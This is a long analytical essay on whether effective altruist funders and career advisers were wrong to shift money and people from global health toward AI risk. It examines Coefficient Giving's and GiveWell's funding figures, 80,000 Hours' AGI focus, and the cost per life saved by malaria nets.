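# Was It a Mistake to Move Resources from Global Health to AI Risk? The Critics' Case

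## What the critics object to, and what has to be shown

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In its early years it was best known for donations to global health programmes, which prevent death and disease in poor countries, with malaria bed nets as the standard example. Since the middle of the 2010s, and more visibly since 2025, some funders, career advisers and donors in and around the movement have put a growing share of their effort into the risks of artificial intelligence, partly because they expect very capable AI soon. Critics call this a mistake, but they mean different things by it, so evidence that settles one version of the complaint may not settle another.

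### From bed nets to AI

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their shoes. He argued that people in rich countries are constantly in a similar position, because cheap health measures can save children far away. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, recalls that this thought experiment helped inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement.

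The students combined Singer's duty with some arithmetic, which 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* still sets out. A person on the US poverty line has about 20 times the income of the world's poorest 800 million, so a dollar should do about 20 times as much good for them. Choosing the best health programmes instead of average ones may multiply the benefit by another five. Together, these two factors make giving abroad about 100 times as effective as giving at home. Both are rough, but a donor can accept them without any view about the future, because researchers have tested many of the programmes in randomised trials. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that the development economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered such trials before EA existed, and won a Nobel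 Prize for it in 2019.

GiveWell, which started in 2007, researches charities to find the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and tells donors where to give. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists GiveWell's top charities, which hand out bed nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to have their babies vaccinated. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs Shrinking Aid* (2025), its co-founder Elie Hassenfeld said that GiveWell had directed over $2 billion so far, which should save more than 300,000 lives.

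Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants, mostly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It funds global health, AI safety and several other causes, and chooses among them by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much of a problem an extra unit of money or work would solve). Such a grantmaker also needs a funding bar, the least good per dollar it will accept from a grant. If the bar for health grants rises, a programme that would have received money last year may get none this year, even though the programme hasn't changed.

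80,000 Hours gives career advice, so the resource it moves is people. By its own account, it started with global poverty in 2009, moved on to factory farming and then to future generations, and settled on AI in 2016. Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, trace the turn to future generations partly to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war leaves no future generations. Most people think the reverse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority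 or, in its strong form, the most important one. The view rests partly on how many future generations there could be. 80,000 Hours calculates that there would be a million over 100 million years, at one generation a century.

AI is a candidate for the largest such risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The worry is that people might lose control of these systems, or that a few people might use them to seize power over everyone else.

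### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People often quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of what a funder needs to know. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 15% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2055, with the remaining 20% for later dates or never. The median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not, is 2034. A second forecaster could have the same median but put the chance by the end of 2028 at only 2%, and the two should then disagree about how much to spend next year.

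Since 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters, has dropped from 50 years until AGI to five, according to 80,000 Hours. A defender of moving resources to AI risk sees the drop as evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected. A sceptic may answer that forecasters who were so far off in 2020 have given little reason to trust their new forecast.

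A reallocation is timeline-driven when a funder or adviser moves money, staff or attention from one cause to another because the timeline has shortened. Whether a given move qualifies depends on the motive, which is often mixed.

### Three charges and the people who press them

Advocates and practitioners of global health mostly care about displacement, the claim that a programme received less than it would have if the money or people had not gone to AI. The mildest version of the underlying idea comes from staff at the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, who argued in 2026 that much of the philanthropic money now coming out of the AI boom should go to global poverty because of how much good each dollar does there. Cuts in government aid have made this argument more urgent. GiveWell reported in February 2026 that the US aid freeze had destabilised global health programmes,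 including some of the most cost-effective it had found, such as those providing malaria nets.

A rise in AI spending does not prove that AI displaced global health, because displacement depends on what would otherwise have happened. The spending totals are also disputed. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), finds that Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 favoured long-term risks over global health by about three to one. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for many years received much more than AI. Davis counts one funder in one year and Robinson speaks of the whole movement over many, so both could be right. The dispute dates back to at least 2022, when Young, in *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather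 Evidence*, responded to a Twitter thread claiming that EA had demoted global development. Young thought the claim was false.

Practitioners have other grievances. Scharpf, who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, complains mainly that Silicon Valley takes credit for the work of development economists and uses the language of altruism to excuse reckless money-making. Both complaints could be true even if global health programs had lost no funding.

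The AI-timeline sceptics object to the forecasts. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that language models lack abilities AGI would need, such as learning and planning, so progress in them is no evidence that AGI is near. This assumes a technical limit that further progress could disprove. More cautious sceptics say only that nobody can forecast AI progress well enough to justify moving money on the basis of the forecasts. *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, an early essay from inside the movement, argues that people are bad at judging long chains of events. If a plan depends on ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, the plan has only a 35% chance of working. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the plan needs all ten steps, and a plan with several routes to success has better odds.

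Critics of longtermism object to the trade itself. People are dying now of diseases that cost little to prevent, and in the critics' view no one may weigh those deaths against benefits to a future that may never come about. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who spent three years at an Oxford institute with close ties to EA, is among the best-informed of these critics. He told Pierson and Gibert that the turn to longtermism was a move from work with strong evidence to work with less. He admires EA's global health programmes, and his case against the trade is mainly about the numbers. On more modest estimates of existential risk, and of how far anyone can reduce it, preventing malaria may do more good. A separate objection is that the trade would be wrong even if the numbers favoured it. Readers drawn to the moral charge should decide which objection they mean, because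 better evidence could answer Thorstad's but never the other.

The three charges are independent of one another. If a donor stops buying nets to pay for AI research and AGI then arrives on the predicted date, the forecast was good but the nets still went unbought. Or the forecasts might be worthless, but if all the AI money came from software engineers who would never have given to a malaria charity, no child went without a net because they wasted it. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let a child die for the sake of a slightly safer distant future will think so however good the forecasters are, and whether or not any funder has yet faced that choice. Defenders therefore can't answer the displacement charge by praising the forecasts, and critics can't treat a failed forecast as proof that health programmes lost money.

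### Two senses of "mistake"

A decision can be a mistake because it was unreasonable on the evidence of the time, or because it turned out badly. 80,000 Hours relied on this distinction when it announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. Its staff admitted that they were "taking a bet" that might not work out, but defended it as right "ex ante and in expectation". Ex ante means judged on what people knew beforehand, and in expectation means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

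A health ministry that buys extra mosquito nets because meteorologists predict heavy rains has acted sensibly even if the rains never come. Likewise, a donor who backs AI research on a hunch, without good evidence, is careless even if the money happens to fund the one result that averts a disaster.

To show that a decision was unreasonable, a critic has to specify who made it and when. A grantmaker in 2016 could know far less about AI than a careers adviser in 2025, so a verdict on one does not carry over to the other. Showing that the decision turned out badly is harder. Trials in global health have control groups, so researchers can estimate what would have happened without the programme. AI safety research has no such comparison, because we will observe only one future. If no catastrophe comes, that will be equally consistent with safety research having prevented one and with there never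 having been any danger.

### Reasons for AI work that need no short timeline

The case for working on AI does not rest only on short timelines, though much of the argument treats it as if it did. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when many AI researchers were only beginning to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. In 2025 its staff called AGI by 2030 plausible, and said this was much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Before they thought AGI could come so soon, the ranking rested on the size of the danger and the small number of people working on it, which 80,000 Hours still puts at about 1,000 for the alignment and control of AI.

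People in EA favoured work on existential risk well before they thought AGI was close, and one of the movement's harshest critics has collected some of the best evidence for this. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes forum posts from 2011 onwards to argue that EA's leaders cared about existential risk all along and used global poverty as a recruiting pitch. In one, William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote in 2012 that for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk dwarfs relieving poverty. In the same message, he called saving a life in the developing world a good thing. The quotations don't prove that there was a plan to deceive donors from the start, although some of the writers plainly did want to keep AI out of public view.

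Critics can also attack these older reasons. Jacobin argues that AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a technical plan for safe AI, and not neglected, because investment is pouring into Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as safety-minded. The tractability objection is serious, but the objection about neglect is weaker, because most of the money invested in an AI company pays for building AI.

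A short timeline adds urgency, and so a reason to drop other work. It also changes whose lives are at stake. If AGI is a century off, the case for working on it now rests largely on people not yet born, but if it may come within five years and may be dangerous, the people in danger are alive today. Thorstad himself notes that since about 2024 some in EA have argued that one need not be a longtermist to worry about AI. Refuting only longtermism or only short timelines therefore leaves the other argument for AI work unanswered. Some defenders want to allow for both short and long timelines. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges the movement to prepare for a world with AGI, but he allows a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years and wants the global health work to continue.

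### What a judge of the dispute has to ask

The order matters here, because several of the later questions have little practical point if the earlier ones come out a certain way.

1. Did money and people in fact leave global health for AI, or did AI grow on money that health programmes would never have seen?
2. What would the missing money have bought, in lives and in illness prevented?
3. If AGI really is close, is saving a life today worth less than it would otherwise be, or more?
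4. What reasons do sceptics give for refusing to act on short timelines, and do those reasons hold even for someone who thinks a short timeline fairly likely?
5. How have the forecasts done so far, the sceptics' own included?
6. How much would a dollar spent on AI risk have to achieve to match a dollar spent on nets or vaccines, and is there evidence that it achieves that?
7. Supposing the numbers favour AI, is it permissible to let people die now for the sake of a future that may not come about?
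8. Who gains from the shift, and will the fortunes that people are making from AI end up paying for more global health work or less?

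## Did money and people leave global health?

Displacement is the difference between what health programmes received and what they would have received otherwise, but only the amount they received is on record. A critic has to check the dollars as well as health's share of the funding. If a foundation gives health $60 million out of $100 million one year and $90 million out of $300 million the next, health's share has halved, but its programmes have $30 million more to spend. The reasons the funder gave at the time also matter, because a foundation that cuts a grant after a stock market crash has not moved the money to AI. When one fortune pays for both malaria nets and AI research, each dollar can go to only one of them, but it is hardest to establish where the money would otherwise have gone.

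### One funder's promises, year by year

If AI safety funding displaced global health funding anywhere, the effect should be visible at Coefficient Giving. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), has historically been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends.

By late 2017, the funder then called Open Philanthropy had already decided to put most of its giving outside global health and development, according to a GiveWell document on GiveWell's own fundraising. GiveWell responded by building a team to find other donors. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, adds that the funder had roughly planned to give GiveWell's recommendations 10% of everything it would eventually give away. Most of the fortune was therefore never meant for global health, and anyone who assumes that it was will greatly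 overestimate how much money other causes diverted from it.

The table below shows how much the funder promised to GiveWell's recommendations each year, alongside its AI safety grants and total giving. The AI figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and start in 2024, the first year given in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety | All causes | Funder's main reasons for the GiveWell figure |
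|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $100m | – | – | – |
| 2021 | $300m | – | over $400m | GiveWell found more good programmes; assets grew; lower funding bar |
| 2022 | $350m | – | over $650m | More good programmes again, but a 40% fall in assets ruled out the planned $500m |
| 2023 | $100m | – | over $750m | Lower assets; more for catastrophic risks; better options in newer programmes |
| 2024 | $100m | $168m | – | Second year of a three-year promise |
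| 2025 | $100m | $351m | over $1bn | Third year of the same promise |
| 2026 | $175m, raised to $1bn | over $1bn (expected) | – | Assets up; more money expected from other donors; lower funding bar |

The totals for all causes come from the funder's annual reviews: *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger), the review of 2022 (Open Philanthropy, 2023), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), and *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

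The GiveWell column lists promised funding, which varied more than the funding that reached programmes. GiveWell spent about $280 million of the $300 million promised for 2021. It later spread its remaining money over several years, with the funder's approval. In the year to January 2026, it granted $128 million of Coefficient Giving's money, although only $100 million had come due.

The stated reasons for the changes up to 2022 did not involve AI. In November 2021 Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, tripled that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities and announced tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two years. After share prices fell, Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, cut the 2022 figure to $350 million, which was still more than the 2021 allocation.

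They also explained why a fall in the market affects GiveWell's programmes more than others. A charity that hands out bed nets can spend an extra $10 million almost as well as the last $10 million by moving on to a district with slightly less malaria, but a charity that researches new malaria drugs may not find enough scientists to hire. A great deal of net distribution therefore has nearly the same value, and much of it is just above the funding bar, so a small rise in the bar excludes a lot of it at once. Research grants vary more in value, and most stay well above or well below the bar.

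### The cut of 2023

In October 2023 the funder promised $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, less than a third of the sum for 2022. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, attribute the drop to a higher bar for cost-effectiveness. In mid-2022 a health grant qualified if it bought a year of healthy life for less than about $90. By October 2023 the limit had fallen to about $50.

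The funder gave several reasons for the higher bar. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had also been reconsidering how to divide its money between health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, and this left less for health and wellbeing than staff had expected. Finally, newer health and wellbeing programmes, such as those on air pollution in South Asia and government aid policy, seemed to offer more per dollar than GiveWell's last few recommendations.

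This is the best evidence for displacement, because the funder named the reallocation as one of the causes. The asset figures strengthen it. In July 2022, assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021, and the funder still promised $350 million. By October 2023, assets had recovered slightly, to about a third below their level at the end of 2021, and total giving rose that year. Lower assets explain why the $500 million never came, but they don't explain the cut from $350 million to $100 million very well. Staff may, however, have grown more cautious as the slump approached two years.

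It is unknown how much of the money that was cut went to AI. Some went to other work on health, and some of the money for catastrophic risks went to preventing pandemics. Berger and Oehlsen expected total spending on health and wellbeing to stay at about its 2021 level. They wrote of a growing number of good grants to make against catastrophic risks, and of "events in the world". They didn't specify the events or mention AI timelines, but in 2023 the events could well have included the sudden progress of chatbots.

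Part of the cut may have resulted from a faulty conversion rather than a shift to AI. The funder and GiveWell measure good per dollar in different units, and in 2023 the funder suspected that GiveWell's last recommendations fell up to 30% short of the funder's bar. It warned that this might be its final large commitment. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that staff compared a new set of grants and revised the conversion, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. Under the revised conversion, the 2023 shortfall probably never existed.

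GiveWell had once expected to raise $1 billion in 2025 and to fund any programme that did at least six times as much good per dollar as giving cash to people in extreme poverty. After learning of the cut, it raised that threshold to ten times, so programmes between six and ten had to find money elsewhere. Other donors did not fill the gap at first. In April 2023, GiveWell's middle projection for 2024 was $421 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, but it raised only $307 million from them.

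The size of the loss depends on how much funding the programmes could have expected. Compared with 2020, there was no loss. If the funder had kept to its 2022 level, GiveWell's recommendations would have received $250 million more each year from 2023 to 2025, or $750 million in total. Measured against the funder's tentative 2021 plan, the gap is larger, at $400 million for 2023 alone, but the funder made that plan near the top of the market and had said it might revise it. The 2022 level seems the fairest baseline, since the funder chose it after the crash. Even then, $750 million is an upper limit on the loss due to AI, because AI was only one of several reasons for the cut.

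### Two sets of figures for 2025

Critics usually cite each cause's share of funding, and Jacob Davis gave the most recent figures in Jacobin in November 2026. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, he counts nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk", most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. Yet Coefficient Giving, in *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), put its 2025 grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million.

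Most of the difference comes from how the categories are defined. The funder's $400 million includes campaigns for better treatment of chickens in Europe and for denser housing in California, as well as work on lead poisoning, tuberculosis and air pollution. Few people would call Californian housing policy global health, so Davis's narrower category is fairer for judging whether AI displaced global health. His figures also include about $200 million for causes that are neither health nor long-term risk, and this presumably covers much of what the funder counts as wellbeing.

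The totals don't match either, since Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Davis took his numbers from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects published grants, and grants are published some time after they are made. A user noticed early on that the site showed none of Coefficient Giving's grants after September, and its maker then fixed the problem. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post that adds up grants across the movement, suspected that Coefficient Giving's own list was missing as much as half of its 2025 grants for catastrophic risks. If so, Davis undercounted the AI side.

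By Davis's count, 58% of the money went to long-term risks and 18% to global health. Subtracting the funder's $400 million from its $1 billion gives a similar share for catastrophic risks, about 60%. By contrast, *Historical EA funding data* (2022) covers $2.6 billion of the movement's grants going back to 2012, about 63% of which went to global health. The two records aren't directly comparable, but global health's share has clearly fallen at the largest funder.

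The evidence on money is less clear. The 2025 post first argued that AI and other long-term causes were crowding out global health, then withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied more data. One reader pointed out that, after inflation, grants for global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for long-term risks fell by 13%. Those were the years after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to long-term causes. With the added data, GiveWell's funding looked steady, though it was not growing as fast as the movement's total funding.

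Individual donors kept giving to global health. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year, its highest total yet, and $516 million of it came from individuals and family foundations. Returning donors gave 77% more. GiveWell's total grants rose slightly, although grants to its top charities, which include the bed net programme, fell by 59%, from $302 million to $125 million. GiveWell attributes the fall to what those charities needed that year, and it sent the money to other health programmes.

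Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants grew in 2025 without requiring a cut anywhere else. They rose by $183 million, while its total giving rose by more than half, or at least $330 million. Defenders can say that AI grew out of new money, but critics are right that this money could have bought bed nets, because most of it came from the same foundation. The chief executive concedes in a letter that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes.

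### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving first promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026. Even that was a relief to GiveWell (2025), which had not expected any support after 2025. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) ranks the reasons for the increase. The most important was that staff expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wanted to fund good programmes now and help charities grow in time to use it. The second was rapid progress in AI, which they saw as a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. They also halved the funding bar, so a health grant now qualifies if it buys a year of healthy life for $100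 or less, and the programme that could do so for $70 qualifies again.

After this, it is hard to argue that AI is depriving global health of money at Coefficient Giving today. In 2025 its AI safety grants were three and a half times what it promised GiveWell, but in 2026 the two are about equal, at roughly $1 billion each. Extra money for health may not even reduce AI work much at the moment, because the AI team says it is limited mainly by a shortage of staff. Davis wrote four months after the announcement, and his totals for 2025 no longer describe the funder's budget.

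The increase is a weaker answer to the complaint about the earlier years, because the money came late. From 2023 to 2026 the funder promised GiveWell $1.3 billion, close to the $1.4 billion it would have promised at $350 million a year. But bed nets bought in 2026 can't protect people who needed them in the 2024 rainy season. GiveWell has lowered its funding threshold to six times the value of giving cash, a level it once expected to reach in 2025, so programmes excluded by the cut can now be funded, but later than they would have been.

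The $1 billion committed to GiveWell is unlikely to all arrive in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) projected about $1 billion in total grants for the year, including money from its many other donors. The funder, Coefficient Giving, calls the increase a one-off surge, and its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that the increase depends on money that may never come. If other donors don't appear, GiveWell could face another drop in funding like the one in 2023, but from a higher level.

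### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

The shift of people, unlike that of money, has a date and a stated reason. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced in March of that year that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI and its risks, because AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It cited Metaculus forecasts, an analysis of the limits on scaling up AI by the research group Epoch, and the views of insiders at the leading companies. Its staff also believed that outsiders could still influence how AGI turned out, before laws and norms had settled, and that few organisations were as well placed to send people into the work.

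80,000 Hours planned to do little or no research on careers outside AI and, for the foreseeable future, to publish no new articles on subjects that did not bear on AGI. Its old articles would stay online but be less prominent. The share of podcast episodes mainly about AI would rise from about 12 of 38 in 2024 to around 80%. The job board would still list jobs outside AI but set a higher standard for them, and its staff would spend less time looking for openings in global health, animal welfare and climate. One-to-one advising changed least, because the advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Work on pandemics and nuclear weapons remained in scope where it would help AI go better.

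The announcement started a long argument on the EA Forum, and several of the critics worked on AI or worried about it. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought the movement's central organisations should not commit entirely to one cause when the case for it was so uncertain. He added that 80,000 Hours had attracted people by appealing to a general wish to do good. Another wanted a sister organisation with a new name to take over the AI work, so that the old one could continue, if only in a lean form. She argued that no small newcomer could replace the thirteen years of trust and search rankings it had built up.

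The staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one, but a new site would take time to find an audience and they thought the matter urgent. They also felt that the existing site misled readers, because it was presented as covering what they most needed to know for a useful career but didn't convey how soon the staff thought AGI might come. For the rest of the field, they pointed to Probably Good, a careers service that leans towards global health, and to Animal Advocacy Careers. Both are much smaller, and readers who don't know about them may never look for them.

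The announcement left university groups with a practical problem. An organiser at the University of Chicago said his group ended its introductory course by asking students to apply for career advice from 80,000 Hours, and would probably stop doing so. Another commenter thought that sending an undecided student there would now feel like a bait and switch. A third thought that if the advice leaned towards AI anyway, it was better to be open about it. The third commenter has a point. The organisers were already uneasy about that leaning when they sent students there, so the announcement mostly removed an appearance of neutrality. But the group still needs somewhere to send its undecided students for advice.

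A commenter also asked whether 80,000 Hours would be discredited for years if AI became impressive but stalled before transforming the world. Arden, a staff member, accepted that it might. She wrote that this outcome would be worse for the organisation but better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have said what they believed at the time. Her answer is honest, but it considers only the harm to 80,000 Hours, and groups that rely on its name would also be harmed even though they didn't make the decision to focus on AI.

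Nick Laing, who complained most about the tone, thought the announcement might feel like a kick in the teeth to people in global health and animal welfare, and that it left out the most serious downsides. The chief executive apologised for the hurt. He wrote that he had come to the movement through global health himself and was grateful to those who worked in it, but he stood by the decision. He argued that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Laing replied that it brought people in anyway.

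The most useful request came from a commenter in a related discussion, who asked 80,000 Hours to name in advance the conditions under which it would return to its broader work, such as investment in AI falling below a stated sum or models failing a stated test by 2030. The staff had promised only to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, and had set what they called a reasonably high threshold for changing it.

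80,000 Hours has since pushed back its forecast. The current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) refers to AGI within the next decade, and according to a note, the staff now think it is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. The strategy hasn't changed, and a delay of a few years need not change it, since AI has been the organization's top problem since 2016. But 80,000 Hours hasn't stated what would change its strategy, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would be enough.

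### Did anyone change careers?

Neither side in that argument offered a count of people who had left global health for AI, and the survey evidence is about opinions. One critic cited the EA Survey, a poll of people in the movement. Most respondents did not choose existential risk as their top cause, and about 30% said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on the cause they cared about most. Those figures suggest that a narrower 80,000 Hours will lose some recruits, and that its priorities differ from those of many people it serves. That difference already existed around 2012, when 34% of 80,000 Hours' members said in a survey that they intended to give to work on existential risk.

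The available evidence suggests that staff did not leave global health en masse. GiveWell's research team more than doubled in the four years to 2025. MATS, one of the main AI safety training programmes, grew out of a student project to prepare software engineers for careers in the field, and few software engineers would otherwise have worked in global health.

Global health is more likely to lose people who have not yet chosen a career. A student who might have worked on lead poisoning but goes into AI policy does not appear in any figures as having left global health. *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a forum post by a newcomer who had not yet started university, gives one example of how much career advice can matter. The newcomer had given up plans for clinical medicine in favour of preventing pandemics because of 80,000 Hours' list of problems. This happened under the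 organisation's old, broad approach, which was already drawing people away from ordinary medicine. The newcomer complained that 80,000 Hours had given no warning of the pivot, leaving other advisers no time to prepare. Someone replied that the shift was a "codification of what has been long true".

### Which version of the charge holds

The charge is true of one funder, Open Philanthropy, from 2023 to 2025. In those years, the programmes GiveWell recommends received less than they would have if Open Philanthropy had not moved money towards catastrophic risks, and for a time other donors did not make up the difference. The loss was at most about $750 million. Only part of that was due to AI, and nobody has published how much. The broader claim, that effective altruism abandoned global health, is wrong. GiveWell raised a record sum in 2025 and has been promised far more for 2026. Global health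 now gets a smaller share of the budget, but because the budget is growing, a smaller share does not in itself mean fewer bed nets.

Critics will also find it hard to blame short timelines in particular. The funder did not mention timelines when it made its one large cut. 80,000 Hours did act on its timeline, but it moved advice and attention, and no one has measured how that affected global health.

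## What the money would have bought in global health

Between 2023 and 2025, Open Philanthropy's cut took at most $750 million from the programmes GiveWell recommends. To estimate how many deaths that money could have prevented, critics need a cost per life saved, and nearly everyone in this dispute uses GiveWell's. That figure is far higher than charity advertising has sometimes suggested. GiveWell (2017) recounts that the American campaign Nothing But Nets told donors that $100 spent on ten nets would save ten lives. But most children who get a net would have survived without it, so saving one life takes hundreds of nets.

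### From a trial to a price per life

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) starts from a review that pooled randomised trials and found that handing out treated nets cuts malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell adjusts this figure for each place, partly because many mosquitoes now resist the insecticide, and assumes that deaths fall about as much as cases do. It then has to estimate how many children a grant protects and how many of them malaria would otherwise have killed.

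In August 2025, for example, GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation $9.6 million to distribute mosquito nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (GiveWell 2026). An earlier grant had paid for the nets, but GiveWell counts a dollar spent on delivery as having the same effect as a dollar spent on nets.

1. Getting a net to one child under five costs about $24, so $9.6 million reaches about 400,000 children.
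2. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves roughly 300,000 who gain protection.
3. A net in Ituri protects well for about a year and a half, so the grant buys about 450,000 child-years of protection.
4. Without nets, malaria kills about 1.1% of young children there each year, directly or by making other illnesses fatal. Over 450,000 child-years, that comes to about 5,000 deaths.
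5. Nets prevent about half of those deaths, or 2,500.
6. Dividing $9.6 million by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per death averted.

The $24 in the first step is several times the price of a net because many nets never cover a young child. In GiveWell's 2023 figures for Uganda, a net cost $4.25 to deliver, people used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each one, and 17% of those people were under five. That works out to about $22 per young child covered.

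GiveWell then makes several corrections. For Ituri, it added 53% for benefits and harms outside the main calculation, and subtracted 25% for possible problems in running the campaign and about 5% for the effect on other funders' spending. These nearly cancel out, and the final figure is $3,700 per life saved. Saving young children accounts for 63% of the benefit GiveWell counts. The rest comes from saving older people and from the higher incomes that children may earn later if they avoid malaria.

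The death rate in step four is the least certain number, because doctors record the cause of few deaths in such places. GiveWell's middle range for it is 0.44% to 1.8% a year. That uncertainty alone means the campaign could be less than half as good as the best guess, or 50% better.

The cost of saving a life differs by programme and place. GiveWell (2021, since updated) estimates the average cost across its grants from 2022 to 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments to families who vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. For malaria medicine, the cost was about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo.

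GiveWell's largest grant ever, $276 million in May 2026 for nets across the DRC, looks cheaper per death averted than the average for nets. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), it should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell counts only half of the grant's 92 million nets as additional, because the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some nets itself. The Global Fund will now spend that money on delivery.

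### What the funding bars measure

Saving a child and raising a family's income are different goods, so a funder that pays for both needs a common unit. GiveWell's unit is the good done by doubling one year's consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day. In its 2023 models, preventing the death of a child under five counts as 116 units and preventing an older person's death counts as 73. GiveWell (2023) compares every programme with a benchmark of giving cash to people that poor, which produces about 0.003 units per dollar. A programme at 6x does six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

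GiveWell used to base the benchmark on cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly. It now thinks those transfers do three to four times as much good as it had believed, but it has not changed the benchmark. A grant that barely clears the 6x bar therefore does about one and a half to two times as much good as giving the same money to GiveDirectly.

Coefficient Giving measures good in units of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its 2026 bar is 1,000x, so each dollar it spends must do 1,000 times as much good as that, which works out to $100 per year of healthy life. The previous bar was about 2,000x. Coefficient Giving thinks 1,000x is about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, so its bar is now lower than GiveWell's.

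That conversion is shaky. In the 2025 comparison behind it, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell gave GiveWell's grants nearly the same ratings, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, many of them for policy work and research, about three times as highly as GiveWell did. If GiveWell's lower ratings are right, the advantage that newer programmes of this kind seemed to have at the time of the 2023 cut could disappear.

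When a funder lowers its bar, it can support programmes that it already thought worthwhile but could not afford. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark to six times. It estimated that the change might lead to about $90 million of grants that year that it would not otherwise have made.

However, research capacity was a constraint as well as money. Without the May 2026 grant, about 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign from 2027 to 2029, and GiveWell rates the grant at 16x, far above any of its recent bars. GiveWell could take on a grant of that size partly because its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years. Some very good programmes may have gone unfunded because nobody had investigated them.

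### What $100 million would buy

The DRC grant is a good guide to current prices because it is recent and large. GiveWell's low and high cases for it are 5.4x and 20.8x. The table assumes that deaths averted are proportional to these multiples.

| Case | Cost per life saved | Deaths averted by $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| DRC nets, high case (20.8x) | $3,200 | 32,000 |
| DRC nets, best guess (16x) | $4,100 | 24,000 |
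| DRC nets, low case (5.4x) | $12,200 | 8,000 |
| A life-saving programme just above GiveWell's bar (6x) | about $11,700 | 8,500 |

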